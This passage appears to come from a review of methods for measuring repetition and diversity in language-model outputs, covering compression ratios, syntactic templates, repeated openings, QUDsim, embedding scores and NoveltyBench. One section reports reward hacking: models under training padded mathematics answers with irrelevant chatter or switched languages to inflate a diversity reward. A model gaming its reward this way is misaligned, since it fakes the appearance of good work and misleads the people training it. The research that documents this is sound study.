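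Some compressors can look back much further than gzip. *Self-Index based on LZ77* (2011) contrasts gzip with p7zip, whose range is practically unlimited, and *X3* (2022) found that longer windows improve compression but take more time. A compressor with a longer range would reduce the effect of the order of responses, but its ratios would not be comparable with published gzip figures. With gzip, it makes sense to fix the number of responses, shuffle them several times and report the average and spread of the ratio.

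### A comparison of the scores on news summaries

Chantal Shaib and colleagues posted the first version of *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* in 2024 and published it in December 2025. They calculated these scores on the same texts to see which scores duplicate each other. Six models (Llama-2, GPT-4, FlanT5-XXL, StableLM, Mistral and StableBeluga) summarised 500 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, so each model contributed two cross-prompt sets. The researchers also scored three kinds of human text: the full articles, their first three sentences, and reference summaries. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are useful for comparing the scores but of little use for judging current models.

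The compression ratio had high to moderate correlations with the other n-gram scores. For example, the published figures for the nine text sources on CNN/DailyMail give a correlation of −0.95 between the compression ratio and the n-gram diversity score, though nine points is a small sample. The correlation is negative because the compression ratio rises with repetition while the diversity score falls. The compression ratio was only weakly correlated with Self-BLEU and with a homogenization score based on BERTScore. The type-token scores were also highly correlated with text length, so some of the agreement may only show that several scores respond to length in the same way.

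Shaib and colleagues also wanted scores that separate human from model text. Since longer texts usually look more repetitive, they looked for models whose summaries were shorter than a human text and still less diverse. FlanT5's CNN/DailyMail summaries averaged 64 words and had a compression ratio of 2.45, while the first three sentences of the articles averaged 76 words and had a ratio of 2.37. The best score by this test was a compression ratio for sequences of parts of speech. Shaib and colleagues write that BERTScore and the moving-average type-token ratio showed no differences on CNN/DailyMail. Their table doesn't support this for the moving average, because FlanT5 and GPT-4 both scored lower than the articles' longer opening sentences. Self-repetition was the only score by which some model text was more diverse than human text.

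Speed is a strong argument for the compression ratio, which requires only one pass through the text. Pairwise scores are slow on large collections because 50,000 texts make about 1.25 billion pairs. For instruction datasets of about that size, Shaib and colleagues estimated that Self-BLEU and the homogenization scores would take between 48 and 800 hours, so they left those scores out. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* also chose the compression ratio for its speed and describes pairwise scores as impractical even for a few hundred texts.

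Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting four scores: the compression ratio, the compression ratio of part-of-speech sequences, self-repetition and Self-BLEU. They say researchers must always report text length as well. They chose these scores because they are not strongly correlated with one another, which is good evidence that they aren't redundant. But low correlation doesn't show that each score measures diversity, since a column of random numbers would also have a low correlation with the rest. Establishing that would require people's judgements of which sets are more repetitive, which the study didn't collect. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that such judgements are difficult for long summaries and large datasets.

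Researchers have followed the recommendation to some extent. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used all four scores on synthetic training data that language models had produced by rewriting the same source passages many times. One generator, SEAL, had been trained with reinforcement learning, and its outputs looked strikingly alike. Its compression ratio was 19.2, against 4.2 to 9.0 for the other four methods. SEAL also had the highest Self-BLEU, but it was only 0.006, against 0.001 to 0.003 for the others. Self-BLEU runs from 0 to 1, so anyone who looked at that number alone would think SEAL's outputs had almost no overlap. Self-BLEU was similarly low in the news study, where it never exceeded 0.047, probably because most pairs of summaries about different articles have no 4-gram in common and so score zero.

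In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report eleven diversity measures, on the grounds that no single one gives a complete evaluation.

### Text length

Differences in length are the main obstacle to comparing models with any of these scores. In the news study, StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the highest compression ratio on both collections. To see how much of this was due to length, Shaib and colleagues cut every summary of an article to the length of the shortest and recalculated the scores. The table gives the average number of words and the compression ratio (CR) before and after the cut.

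| Text source | CNN/DailyMail words | CR, full | CR, cut | XSum words | CR, full | CR, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 | 21 | 2.28 | 2.23 |
| First three sentences of article | 76 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 56 | 2.32 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 | 62 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| FlanT5 | 64 | 2.45 | 2.29 | 21 | 2.67 | 2.49 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.45 | 2.29 | 88 | 2.46 | 2.21 |
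| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 102 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.50 | 2.32 | 95 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 | 109 | 2.75 | 2.34 |

After the cut, the most repetitive model was no longer StableLM but Llama-2 on CNN/DailyMail and FlanT5 on XSum. All six models still had higher ratios than any of the human texts on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, GPT-4 and StableBeluga had slightly lower ratios than the human reference summaries.

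Llama-2's ratio on CNN/DailyMail rose, although there was less text to repeat. A stock opening in every summary could explain this, because shortening the summaries keeps the openings and removes what follows. But the same model's ratio fell on XSum, so this is only a guess.

The most convincing comparison in the table needs no adjustment for length. On XSum, FlanT5's summaries and the human references were both about 21 words long, yet their compression ratios were 2.67 and 2.28. Lengths also matched in a study where participants wrote alone, with GPT-3 or with a version of GPT-3.5, and the texts averaged between 370 and 375 words in each case. Shaib and colleagues found that these texts had a compression ratio of 2.90 for people writing alone, 2.94 with GPT-3 and 3.06 with the later model. The differences are small, but all their scores differed in the same direction, and length can't explain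 the differences.

Text length has another effect because gzip only finds repetition within a range of 32K bytes. About 105 of the human reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail fit in that range, but only about 41 of StableLM's do, so gzip compares each text with fewer others when the texts are longer.

Self-repetition scores depend on text length. The printed formula, ln(Σ Nᵢ + 1), can be read as adding 1 once, as in the lighthouse example, or once for every 4-gram. The published scores fit the second reading. A text of L words contains L − 3 4-grams, and if none of them occurs elsewhere, the score is ln(L − 3). On XSum, all nine published scores are within 0.1 of that value for a text of average length. StableLM, with 109 words, should get 4.67 from length alone, and its published score is 4.69. Before truncation, the self-repetition column therefore almost entirely reflects text length.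 Truncation gives every source the same baseline, so the remaining differences reflect repetition. On CNN/DailyMail, the human references and GPT-4 both score 2.76 after truncation, while Llama-2 scores 2.85 and StableLM 2.88.

Shaib and colleagues object to truncating as a general practice and consider it unsuitable for leaderboards. Adding a new model may mean truncating every text again and recalculating every score, which is impossible if the earlier outputs aren't available. Truncating also hides repetition near the end of long texts, such as a stock closing paragraph.

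Guo and colleagues instead drew a random sample of 40,000 n-grams from a model's outputs for each n and calculated the share that were distinct. Every model then has the same denominator, and the end of a long response is as likely to be sampled as the beginning. This seems better than truncation for distinct-n, but it doesn't work for compression, which needs running text. Short and long responses still aren't equivalent, because a fixed sample of n-grams comes from fewer responses when the responses are long.

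*Diverse, not Short* (2025) compares each response with others of the same length. Using 800,000 stories from two models, the researchers divided the scores at each word count into ten equal groups, or deciles. They can then place a new story in a decile for its length. This is fair to both long and short stories, but it ranks them one at a time, so it can't detect sameness between them.

### When the score becomes the target

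A model in training can also learn to raise an n-gram score directly. Li and colleagues, who call their diversity-weighted training method Darling, tried replacing its measure of difference in meaning with a count of 4-grams. They gave each response a diversity score:

diversity = (4-grams that occur in no other response) / (all 4-grams in the response)

As before, they multiplied this by the quality reward. Each lighthouse sentence would get 10/12, or 0.83, so the formula would hardly penalise the sentences for being alike.

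The substitute worked moderately well on open-ended requests. The smaller Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 53.8%, close to the result with the original Darling reward. The number of answers distinct in meaning was 3.59, well below Darling's figure but higher than after training on quality alone, so rewarding new wording did produce some new content.

The results were worse in competition mathematics, where the researchers trained a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5% with the 4-gram reward, 23.4% with no diversity reward and 26.9% with Darling. The gap between the first two is small, and three of the four test sets contain only 30 problems each, so these figures alone don't prove much. The texts are better evidence, because Li and colleagues found that the model often raised its diversity score by writing in another language or commenting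 on the problem's difficulty. In one example it gave its final answer, then added notes on what had been tricky, what it had learned and how hard the question would be in a school competition.

Suppose a solution contains 200 4-grams and 120 of them occur in no other response, for a diversity of 0.6. Adding chatter with another 200 4-grams, none of which occur in other responses, raises this to 320/400, or 0.8. The automatic checker evaluates only the final answer, so the quality reward stays the same and the total reward rises by a third, even though the mathematics is no more varied.

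The weak check on quality probably matters as much as the choice of n-grams. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* describes the same behaviour with another diversity reward. When only the final answer to a school mathematics problem counted towards quality, the model answered correctly and then added irrelevant text. To stop this, the researchers multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between prompt and response, but the model switched to padding superficially related to the question. The problem didn't occur when a reward model scored the entire response.

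N-gram counts may be more useful for monitoring training than for steering it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tracks repeated n-grams as a warning sign that a model is exploiting a judge that overlooks repetition. On the paper's repetition score, where lower is better, Qwen3-4B scored 11.51 before training, 13.58 after training with RaR, a comparison method, and 7.52 after training with the paper's own method.

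## Counting repeated sentence patterns

In the lighthouse set, 87% of the word 4-grams are distinct, but only 20% (12 of 60) of the part-of-speech tag 4-grams are, because all five sentences have the same tag sequence.

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding such sequences in large collections. A program called a tagger first labels each word with one of 36 parts of speech, such as DT for a determiner like "the", JJ for an adjective, NN for a singular noun and IN for a preposition. The software then counts every run of n tags, where n is from 4 to 8, and keeps the 100 most frequent runs as templates. Finally, it extracts the words that match each template from the texts so that a person can read them.

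Here are two phrases that share a seven-tag template, one from a film summary and one from a news summary:

| Tag | DT | JJ | NN | IN | DT | JJ | NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | a | romantic | comedy | about | a | corporate | executive |
| News | a | humorous | insight | into | the | perceived | class |

They share only the word "a", so a score that counts word pairs or longer n-grams would find no overlap.

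A template becomes noticeable when one model uses it often. OLMo-7B, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, summarised reviews of 500 films. In 103 of the summaries, it used a verb followed by a determiner, two adjectives joined by "and", and a noun, as in "creates a unique and intense viewing experience".

### Three scores

Shaib and colleagues calculate three numbers. The first is the compression ratio from the previous section, applied to tags instead of words:

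CR-POS = size of the joined tag sequences / size after compression

The second is the template rate:

TR = texts that contain at least one template / all texts

The third, templates per token, adjusts for text length:

TPT = average number of templates per text / average number of words per text

Each lighthouse sentence has 15 words and therefore ten runs of six tags, all of which occur in the other four sentences. The template rate is 100%, and there are 10/15, or 0.67, templates per token. Real collections have far fewer templates per token, since few texts consist entirely of templates.

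Tags compress much better than words because there are only 36 of them. The human reference summaries in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* have a compression ratio of 2.28 for words and 5.33 for tags. On the CNN/DailyMail articles, the three kinds of human text had tag ratios between 5.33 and 5.54, and five of the six models scored between 5.61 and 5.94. The sixth, GPT-4, scored 5.46, which is within the human range. Text length doesn't explain the other models' higher ratios, because the full articles averaged 452 words and had a lower ratio than FlanT5's 64-word summaries.

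### Templates in summaries

For their main test, Shaib and colleagues had models summarise film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, medical studies from Cochrane reviews, and news from CNN/DailyMail. The nine models in their results date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and several smaller ones. Each model summarised 500 items from each source, always picking the most likely next token. The table shows the results for six-tag templates.

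| Task | Source | Average words | CR-POS | Template rate | Templates per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Human references | 25 | 5.31 | 46.4% | 0.040 |
| Films | Input reviews | 668 | 5.82 | 29.3% | 0.001 |
| Films | Nine models | 93–204 | 6.11–6.87 | 89.2–99.6% | 0.041–0.151 |
| Medicine | Human references | 74 | 5.63 | 83.3% | 0.049 |
| Medicine | Input studies | 1,555 | 5.96 | 98.5% | 0.021 |
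| Medicine | Nine models | 70–561 | 6.10–7.82 | 67.0–99.7% | 0.011–0.052 |
| News | Human references | 58 | 5.33 | 36.0% | 0.013 |
| News | Input articles | 515 | 5.54 | 98.4% | 0.020 |
| News | Nine models | 133–177 | 5.59–6.65 | 83.2–97.4% | 0.024–0.042 |

The best-known finding is that 95% of the models' film summaries contained a template, compared with 38% of the human texts. The 38% figure is the average of the two human rows, 46.4% and 29.3%.

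The second of those figures looks wrong. The film reviews average 668 words, and 98% of news articles of similar length contain a template. At 0.001 templates per token, 500 sets of reviews would contain only about 330 template matches, or about three for each of the 100 templates. The reference summaries contain about 500 matches in a twenty-seventh as much text. Perhaps something went wrong in processing the reviews, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

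Even comparing 46% for people with 95% for models is unfair, because the models wrote four to eight times as much. If each 25-word piece of a longer text independently had a 46.4% chance of containing a template, a text as long as OLMo's summaries (194 words) would contain at least one template 99% of the time, and one as long as Alpaca-13B's (93 words) 90% of the time. The actual rates were 97% and 89%. Across all nine models, this rough calculation gives an average of 95%, and the average in the table of results is 96%. Length alone could therefore account for nearly all of the gap on film reviews.

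The same calculation for news predicts an average of 68%, but the models reached 90%. This is some evidence of extra repetition in the news summaries after allowing for length.

### Adjusting for length

Because of this problem, Shaib and colleagues also report templates per token, and they conclude that most models still produce more templates than human authors. On film reviews this is true, but the difference is often small. The human references have 0.040 templates per token, OLMo and GPT-4o have 0.041, and Mistral-7B has 0.043. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models have far more, at 0.123 and 0.151. On news, all nine models have at least 0.024, nearly twice the figure for the references. The human-written articles are closer to the models, at 0.020.

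On medical reviews, seven of the nine models have lower template rates than the human references. Cochrane reviews follow strict guidelines and tend to end with a phrase like "there is insufficient evidence to support" a treatment. A template count therefore needs a human baseline from the same genre. The comparison also depends on template length, as Shaib and colleagues found that most models had higher rates than the medical references only for templates of six tags or more.

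Templates per token is also biased, probably in the models' favour. The 500 human film summaries contain only about 12,500 words, so at 0.040 templates per token, each of their 100 templates occurs about five times. OLMo's summaries contain about 97,000 words, so each of its templates occurs about forty times. A tag sequence that occurs five times in 500 summaries is hardly a habit, and in a small sample some sequences make the top 100 by chance. A better test would take the same number of words from each source, find the templates in one half of the texts and count them in the other half.

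The compression ratio gives the most consistent result. In all three tasks, every model's output had a higher ratio than both kinds of human text. The margin is sometimes tiny (5.59 against 5.54 on news), and the ratio also reflects repetition within each text. But it doesn't depend on a list of 100 templates, and length can't explain why the models' summaries compress better than the input documents, which are several times as long.

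Tang and colleagues controlled for length more directly in their study of synthetic training data. They discarded texts of fewer than 100 words and cut the rest to exactly 100 words before compressing the tags.

### Sampling settings and instructions

Shaib and colleagues tested whether more random sampling reduces templates, as it should if templates come from always picking the most likely token. They ran OLMo on film reviews with temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95 and top-p values in the same range, and the template rate stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%. They take this as a sign that templates appear in summaries whatever the sampling strategy.

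The template rate is a poor measure for this test because it was already close to 100% and could rise little further. It also failed to reflect an apparent drop in repetition when OLMo wrote freely, without a summarising task. As the temperature rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the template rate rose from 71.8% to 75.4%, which suggests slightly more repetition, but the tag compression ratio fell from 6.74 to 5.98, which suggests clearly less. On film reviews the ratio fell only from 6.26 to 6.14, so the claim about summaries holds on both measures, at least for this narrow range of temperatures.

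The free-writing test also included a run with no randomness. Its compression ratio was 702.8, presumably because OLMo wrote the same text every time. Its template rate was 100%, barely above the 99% for an ordinary set of summaries.

Changing the instructions had little effect either. Seven prompts moved each model's template rate on film reviews by 3 to 9 points. Adding "and be creative" to "Write a short summary" left the average almost unchanged.

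### The cut-off and the tagger

Keeping 100 templates is a convention. Far fewer texts would contain a template from a list of ten, and almost every text would contain one from a list of a thousand. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) compares two collections of simple children's stories using the usual list of 100 six-tag sequences. The older collection, TinyStories, has a template rate of 100%, so the rate could not rise if the stories became more alike. SimpleStories has a rate of 88.9%. Templates per token, which could still rise, is 0.026 for TinyStories and 0.016 for SimpleStories.

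Some of this difference comes from repeated wording. "Once upon a time" occurs in 59% of the stories in TinyStories, whereas the most common 4-gram in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7%. Any phrase that repeats word for word also repeats its tags, so a high template count isn't enough by itself to show that a model reuses sentence patterns with new wording. Reading the matched text usually shows whether the wording changes.

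Taggers also make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a template that begins with a past participle matches both "diced into perfect cubes" and "groaned on rusty hinges". "Groaned" is almost certainly an ordinary past tense, and the tagger seems to have confused the two forms because they look the same. Shaib and colleagues expect the frequency of common templates to outweigh such errors, which is reasonable when one tagger has processed all the texts. But they used the SpaCy tagger, while *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* used NLTK for its compression ratios, so small differences between the two papers' figures may only reflect the change of tagger.

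### Where the templates come from

OLMo's developers released its training data, Dolma, so researchers can search it for the templates. Shaib and colleagues tagged a random sample of 10 billion tokens and listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences. About three quarters of OLMo's templates were on the list. They also ranked high, with a median position of about 338, compared with 9,651 for other sequences.

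The paper's abstract and body describe the comparison figure differently. According to the abstract, the training data contains 76% of the templates in model text but only 35% of those in "human-authored text". According to the body, the figures are 75% and 34%, and the 34% refers to randomly chosen sequences that are not templates. The body's description fits the rest of the experiment, so it is probably correct.

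Templates would appear on a list of common sequences more often than random sequences even if OLMo had never seen Dolma. Templates are by definition the most frequent sequences in OLMo's output, and a sequence that is frequent in one body of English is likely to be frequent in another. Random sequences are mostly rarer. A more informative comparison would replace them with the most frequent sequences in human summaries that OLMo was not trained on, which is roughly what the abstract describes.

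Shaib and colleagues also examined copies of OLMo saved during training. The first copy, saved after 4 billion tokens, could already predict text that matched templates much more easily than other six-word sequences, with a perplexity of around 200 compared with 500. They infer that the model learns templates early, before the stages of training that turn it into an assistant. This seems right, but common patterns are easy to learn in any case, and the result doesn't rule out that later training makes a model use some of them more often.

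Another experiment gives more direct evidence of copied structure. When prompted with the first 50 tokens of passages that recur in Dolma, its training data, OLMo reproduced 5.3% of the continuations word for word, and 6.4% if only the part-of-speech tags had to match. In one of the additional matches, OLMo wrote "timid, recursive" in place of "shy, redundant". The effect is small, and these passages appeared many times in the training data.

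### Newer models

Few template counts exist for models from 2025 and 2026, and some studies that use the same names measure something else. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) applied all three scores to 100 stories by people and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They redefined the scores to measure repetition within a single story. Their template rate is the share of a story's words that fall within a recurring pattern, so it can't detect patterns that recur across stories. The scores had little or no correlation with readers' ratings of creativity. The strongest was a positive correlation of 0.29 between tag compression and how elaborate a story seemed.

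*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) reports relatively high tag compression ratios for human writing, which seems to contradict Shaib and colleagues. But the paper also reports how much the ratio varies between human texts, so it too appears to score each text separately.

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts what makes text "slop", a word for low-quality AI writing. Seven mentioned repetition and only two mentioned templated writing. The researchers group both under structure and measure templated writing with syntactic templates.

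### Repeated openings

Openings are easier to count than templates, and there are recent figures for them. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, gave 18 current models 112 writing tasks, such as emails and social media posts, and collected up to ten responses to each. For every task they found the most common first five words and the share p of responses that began with them. Even if all N responses open differently, p is 1/N, so they subtract that floor:

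score = 100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

Here p is the average over all tasks. The lighthouse set would score 100, because every sentence begins "The old keeper had not". DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest score, 24.8, and Mistral Large the highest, 91.2. This means that, out of ten responses per task, an average of about three from DeepSeek shared an opening, and about nine from Mistral. The median score was 48.7, or a little over five responses in ten. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.3, Claude Fable 5 65.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 38.0.

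Some of this repetition is ordinary politeness. In most of the email tasks, the most common opening was a greeting to the person named in the prompt. Removing greetings and headings lowered the scores by 1.2 to 8.7 points but hardly changed the models' ranking, and Mistral Large still scored 90.0. Roongta and colleagues attribute 39% of the explained variation in repeated openings to the task and 61% to the model.

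The study has no human responses to the same tasks, so it can't show how often people would have opened their responses the same way. It also used each service's default sampling settings and didn't record the temperatures, so the scores apply to each model as its provider served it.

The measure counts only exact matches, so it can miss similar openings. "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" count as different, and so would "The old keeper had not" and "The young captain had never", which share all five part-of-speech tags. Roongta and colleagues suggest adding syntactic templates in future. SlopBench also measures how much paragraphs vary in length, but only within each response, so it would not detect that ten emails had the same paragraph plan.

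### The order of ideas

Two stories can follow the same plan without sharing sentence patterns. One might be about a lighthouse and the other about a space station, but both introduce a lonely routine, interrupt it with a message and end with a secret from the past. In *QUDsim*, Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to measure this kind of similarity by treating a text as a series of answers to unstated questions, which linguists call questions under discussion.

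They have GPT-4o divide each text into segments on a single topic, strip out names and details, and write one or two general questions that each segment answers. GPT-4o then looks for sentences in the other text that answer the same questions. For segment i of the first text and segment j of the second, the similarity in one direction is

sim(i → j) = average over i's questions of (answering sentences in j / answering sentences in the whole second text)

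If four sentences in the space-station story answer "What interrupts the routine?" and three of them are in its second segment, that question contributes 3/4. The researchers repeat the calculation in the other direction and take the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low. Two segments count as aligned if the similarity in both directions passes a threshold.

Namuduri and colleagues tested this on 100 obituaries, stories and blog posts, 90 of them by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash and ten by people. Many came from pairs of prompts that differed in one detail. In one pair, the head of NASA has to tell the incoming president why a fact about the Earth has been kept secret. In one version the Earth is flat, and in the other it is the centre of the solar system. Gemini wrote both stories as a briefing about how and why officials had kept the secret,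 followed by reflections on the burden of preventing upheaval. GPT-4o's flat-Earth story had the same structure. A person who answered the flat-Earth prompt wrote a series of memories instead, so the prompt didn't require that structure.

The measure is only moderately reliable. Six linguistics students answered the same kind of questions by hand, and the researchers compared the resulting alignments with the automatic ones. QUDsim's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, was 0.38 out of 1. Asking GPT-4o-mini to rate structural similarity gave 0.36, and embeddings gave 0.29. QUDsim did better than GPT-4o-mini on stories (0.32 against 0.24) but worse on obituaries (0.39 against 0.44). The test probably favours QUDsim, since the students' alignments came from its own question-and-answer procedure. The task is also hard for people. On average, the sentences two students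 chose as answers overlapped by only 45%.

Namuduri and colleagues count a discourse template wherever consecutive segments in one text align with consecutive segments in another. Pairs of texts by different models shared between 0.8 and 1.2 two-segment templates on average. GPT-4o shared 0.4 with human writers, and Gemini shared 0.3 with them, which supports the view that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. Claude is an exception, because it shared 0.9 with human writers and only 0.8 with Gemini. The difference is clearer for three-segment templates, with 0.27 for every pair of models and 0.10 or less between models and people. But there are only ten human texts, and they average 1,216 words against 455 for the models' texts, so the human figures could easily change in a larger sample.

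## Comparing responses by meaning

The sentence "Nobody climbed those stairs any more, so who was humming?" repeats the lighthouse sentences' idea of interrupted solitude, but counts of n-grams, tags and openings would all treat it as new. To detect such repetition, researchers compare embeddings, group responses that mean the same thing, or use a language model to judge how similar the responses are. All of these methods rely on a trained model to assess similarity, which makes them harder to check than a word count.

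### The geometry of embeddings

An embedding turns each response into an arrow, and the simplest summary of a set is the average cosine over all pairs of arrows:

mean cosine = Σ cos(i, j) / (n(n − 1)/2), for all pairs i < j

Suppose the sentence about the letter and the one about the stranger's knock have a cosine of 0.9, and the drunk architect has a cosine of 0.2 with each of them. The mean is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or 0.43. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, subtract each cosine from 1 to get a distance, average the distances for each prompt, and then give every prompt equal weight. (This is Rao's quadratic entropy without the pairs that match a response with itself.)

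Effective rank and the Vendi Score instead estimate how many directions the arrows spread out in. If all the arrows point the same way, there is one direction. If n arrows are all at right angles, there are n. For effective rank, scale every embedding to length 1 and stack them as the rows of a matrix. The matrix has singular values σₖ, which measure how strongly the set extends in each direction. Turn these into shares and take the exponential of their entropy:

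effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σσ

The Vendi Score starts from the table of similarities between responses, with 1s on the diagonal. Divide the table by n and its eigenvalues λₖ add up to 1:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λₖ ln λₖ)

With cosine similarity, these eigenvalues are the squared singular values, rescaled. The Vendi Score therefore differs from the effective rank only in the squaring, which gives more weight to the main direction. For the letter, the knock and the architect, the eigenvalues are 0.66, 0.31 and 0.03. The Vendi Score is 2.1, close to the two ideas a reader would count, and the effective rank is 2.6.

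Two very different sets of responses can have the same mean cosine. If nine of ten responses are identical and the tenth has a cosine of 0 with each of them, then 36 of the 45 pairs have a cosine of 1 and nine have a cosine of 0, so the mean is 0.80. Ten mild rephrasings of a single idea also have a mean of 0.80 if every pair has a cosine of 0.80.

| Set | Mean cosine | Vendi Score | Effective rank |
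|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, knock and architect | 0.43 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Nine identical responses, one exception | 0.80 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Ten mild rephrasings | 0.80 | 2.4 | 7.1 |

The other two scores do separate the sets, but arguably rank them in the wrong order. A reader would find two ideas in the set with the exception and only one among the rephrasings. The rephrasings score higher because small differences in many directions add up. Both scores also rise as more rephrasings are added. Fifty rephrasings with a cosine of 0.80 have a Vendi Score of 3.5, although the extra samples add no new ideas, so comparisons are only fair between sets of equal size.

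A histogram of the 45 cosines would show the difference. So would the average distance from each response to the others, which is 1 for the exception, 0.11 for each of the nine identical responses and 0.20 for every rephrasing. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) use this distance as a training signal, giving more weight to a preferred response that lies far from the other preferred answers to its prompt. They score novelty separately, by measuring how widely the words within a response differ in meaning and comparing the result with the same figure for the other answers.

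Embedding distances between answers to one prompt can be very small. Chen and colleagues developed SEPO, a method that searches for ten differing system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's request) and picks one at random for each response. On a set of mathematics problems, using ten system prompts instead of one raised the mean distance among 20 responses from 0.071 to 0.101, so the mean cosine similarity fell from about 0.93 to 0.90. It is hard to tell from these numbers alone whether a reader would notice the difference.

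The choice of embedding model does not seem to matter much for comparing methods. Chen and colleagues repeated their measurements with three embedding models, and the average diversity scores from any two had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98 across 60 combinations of generator, task and sampling method. One of them, MPNet, processes only the first 384 tokens of a response, so it would miss repetition near the end of a long story.

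### Sorting responses into equivalence classes

A different approach is to group responses that give the same answer and count the groups, or equivalence classes. The difficulty is defining "the same". *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) defines two responses as functionally equivalent if someone who has seen one would probably not benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with identical plots but different character names would be equivalent under this rule.

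NoveltyBench contains 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 themselves, including requests for a random choice ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), a fact with many correct answers, creative writing or an opinion. They took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o to select requests with several valid answers. When they labelled 100 of these conversations by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 85.

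The researchers also labelled 1,100 pairs of responses as equivalent or different. They used 1,000 pairs to train a classifier based on DeBERTa, a relatively small language model, and tested it on the other 100. According to the main text, its accuracy was 79% and its F1 score was 0.811. The appendix gives the same F1 score but an accuracy of 71.0%. The 79% figure is probably correct, because an F1 score of 0.811 on 100 pairs is possible with 21 errors but not with 29.

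An accuracy of 79% on 100 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 86%. It may also be slightly too high, since the appendix suggests that the researchers used these pairs to choose between classifiers and to set the cut-off. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of the classifier on 100 new pairs from another set of prompts. Its accuracy was 88%, but its F1 was only 0.735. Those figures imply that it correctly identified about 17 equivalent pairs and that at least 70 of the 100 pairs were different. A program that always answered "different" would therefore have been right at least 70% of the time.

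To count classes, the software takes the responses in order and compares each one with a random member of every existing class. It puts the response in the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. Distinct-k is the number of classes among k responses. The benchmark uses ten responses sampled at temperature 1.

Random classifier errors make repetitive models look more varied than they are and varied models look less varied. If the classifier were wrong in 20% of comparisons, at random, ten equivalent responses would form about 2.0 classes on average instead of one, and ten different responses would form about 5.5 instead of ten. Some models' averages lie outside the range from 2.0 to 5.5, so the real errors must be rarer or less random on many prompts.

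The distinct count takes no account of quality. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a utility score, based on an imaginary user with limited patience. After each response, the user asks for another with probability p, which they set to 0.8. A response that repeats an earlier class is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality uᵢ:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × uᵢ, over responses i that start a new class

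The quality uᵢ is a reward model's score, converted to a scale from 1 to 10. With ten responses, the first has a weight of 0.224, the second 0.179 and the tenth 0.030. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times gets a utility of only 2.24.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models, mostly from 2024. Here are five of them:

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
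| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Results for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model tested, show why a second score is useful. It gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models, but its utility was below GPT-4o's because so many of its answers were poor.

For a human baseline, eight of the researchers each answered the 100 prompts they had written. Three models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro) each gave eight answers per prompt. The people's answers were more varied. They named eight different cars when asked for the best one to get in 2023, whereas all five of the GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Rewording the prompt for each sample, or telling the model to give every user a novel answer, increased variety only a little.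 When the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, their answers were roughly as varied as the people's.

Zhang and colleagues think their group probably understates human variety, since all eight work or study at one institution. That seems right for opinions about cars. But they were also building a benchmark about variety, which may have encouraged some of them to avoid obvious answers. The comparison is also between eight people and one model, and as they point out, one person asked eight times to name the best car would probably repeat the same answer.

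### Whether the order of responses matters

The utility score depends on the order of the responses. Suppose ten lighthouse stories all have a quality of 8, and nine share one idea while the tenth uses another. If the story with the different idea comes second, the set has a utility of 3.23. If it comes last, the same set has a utility of 2.03. This makes sense for a user who reads responses one by one and may stop at any time, but less sense for an editor who collects ten stories and reads them all.

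Liu and colleagues wanted a score for the second situation, so they proposed diversity coverage. It adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the best possible total:

diversity coverage = Σ quality of distinct answers / (B × maximum quality)

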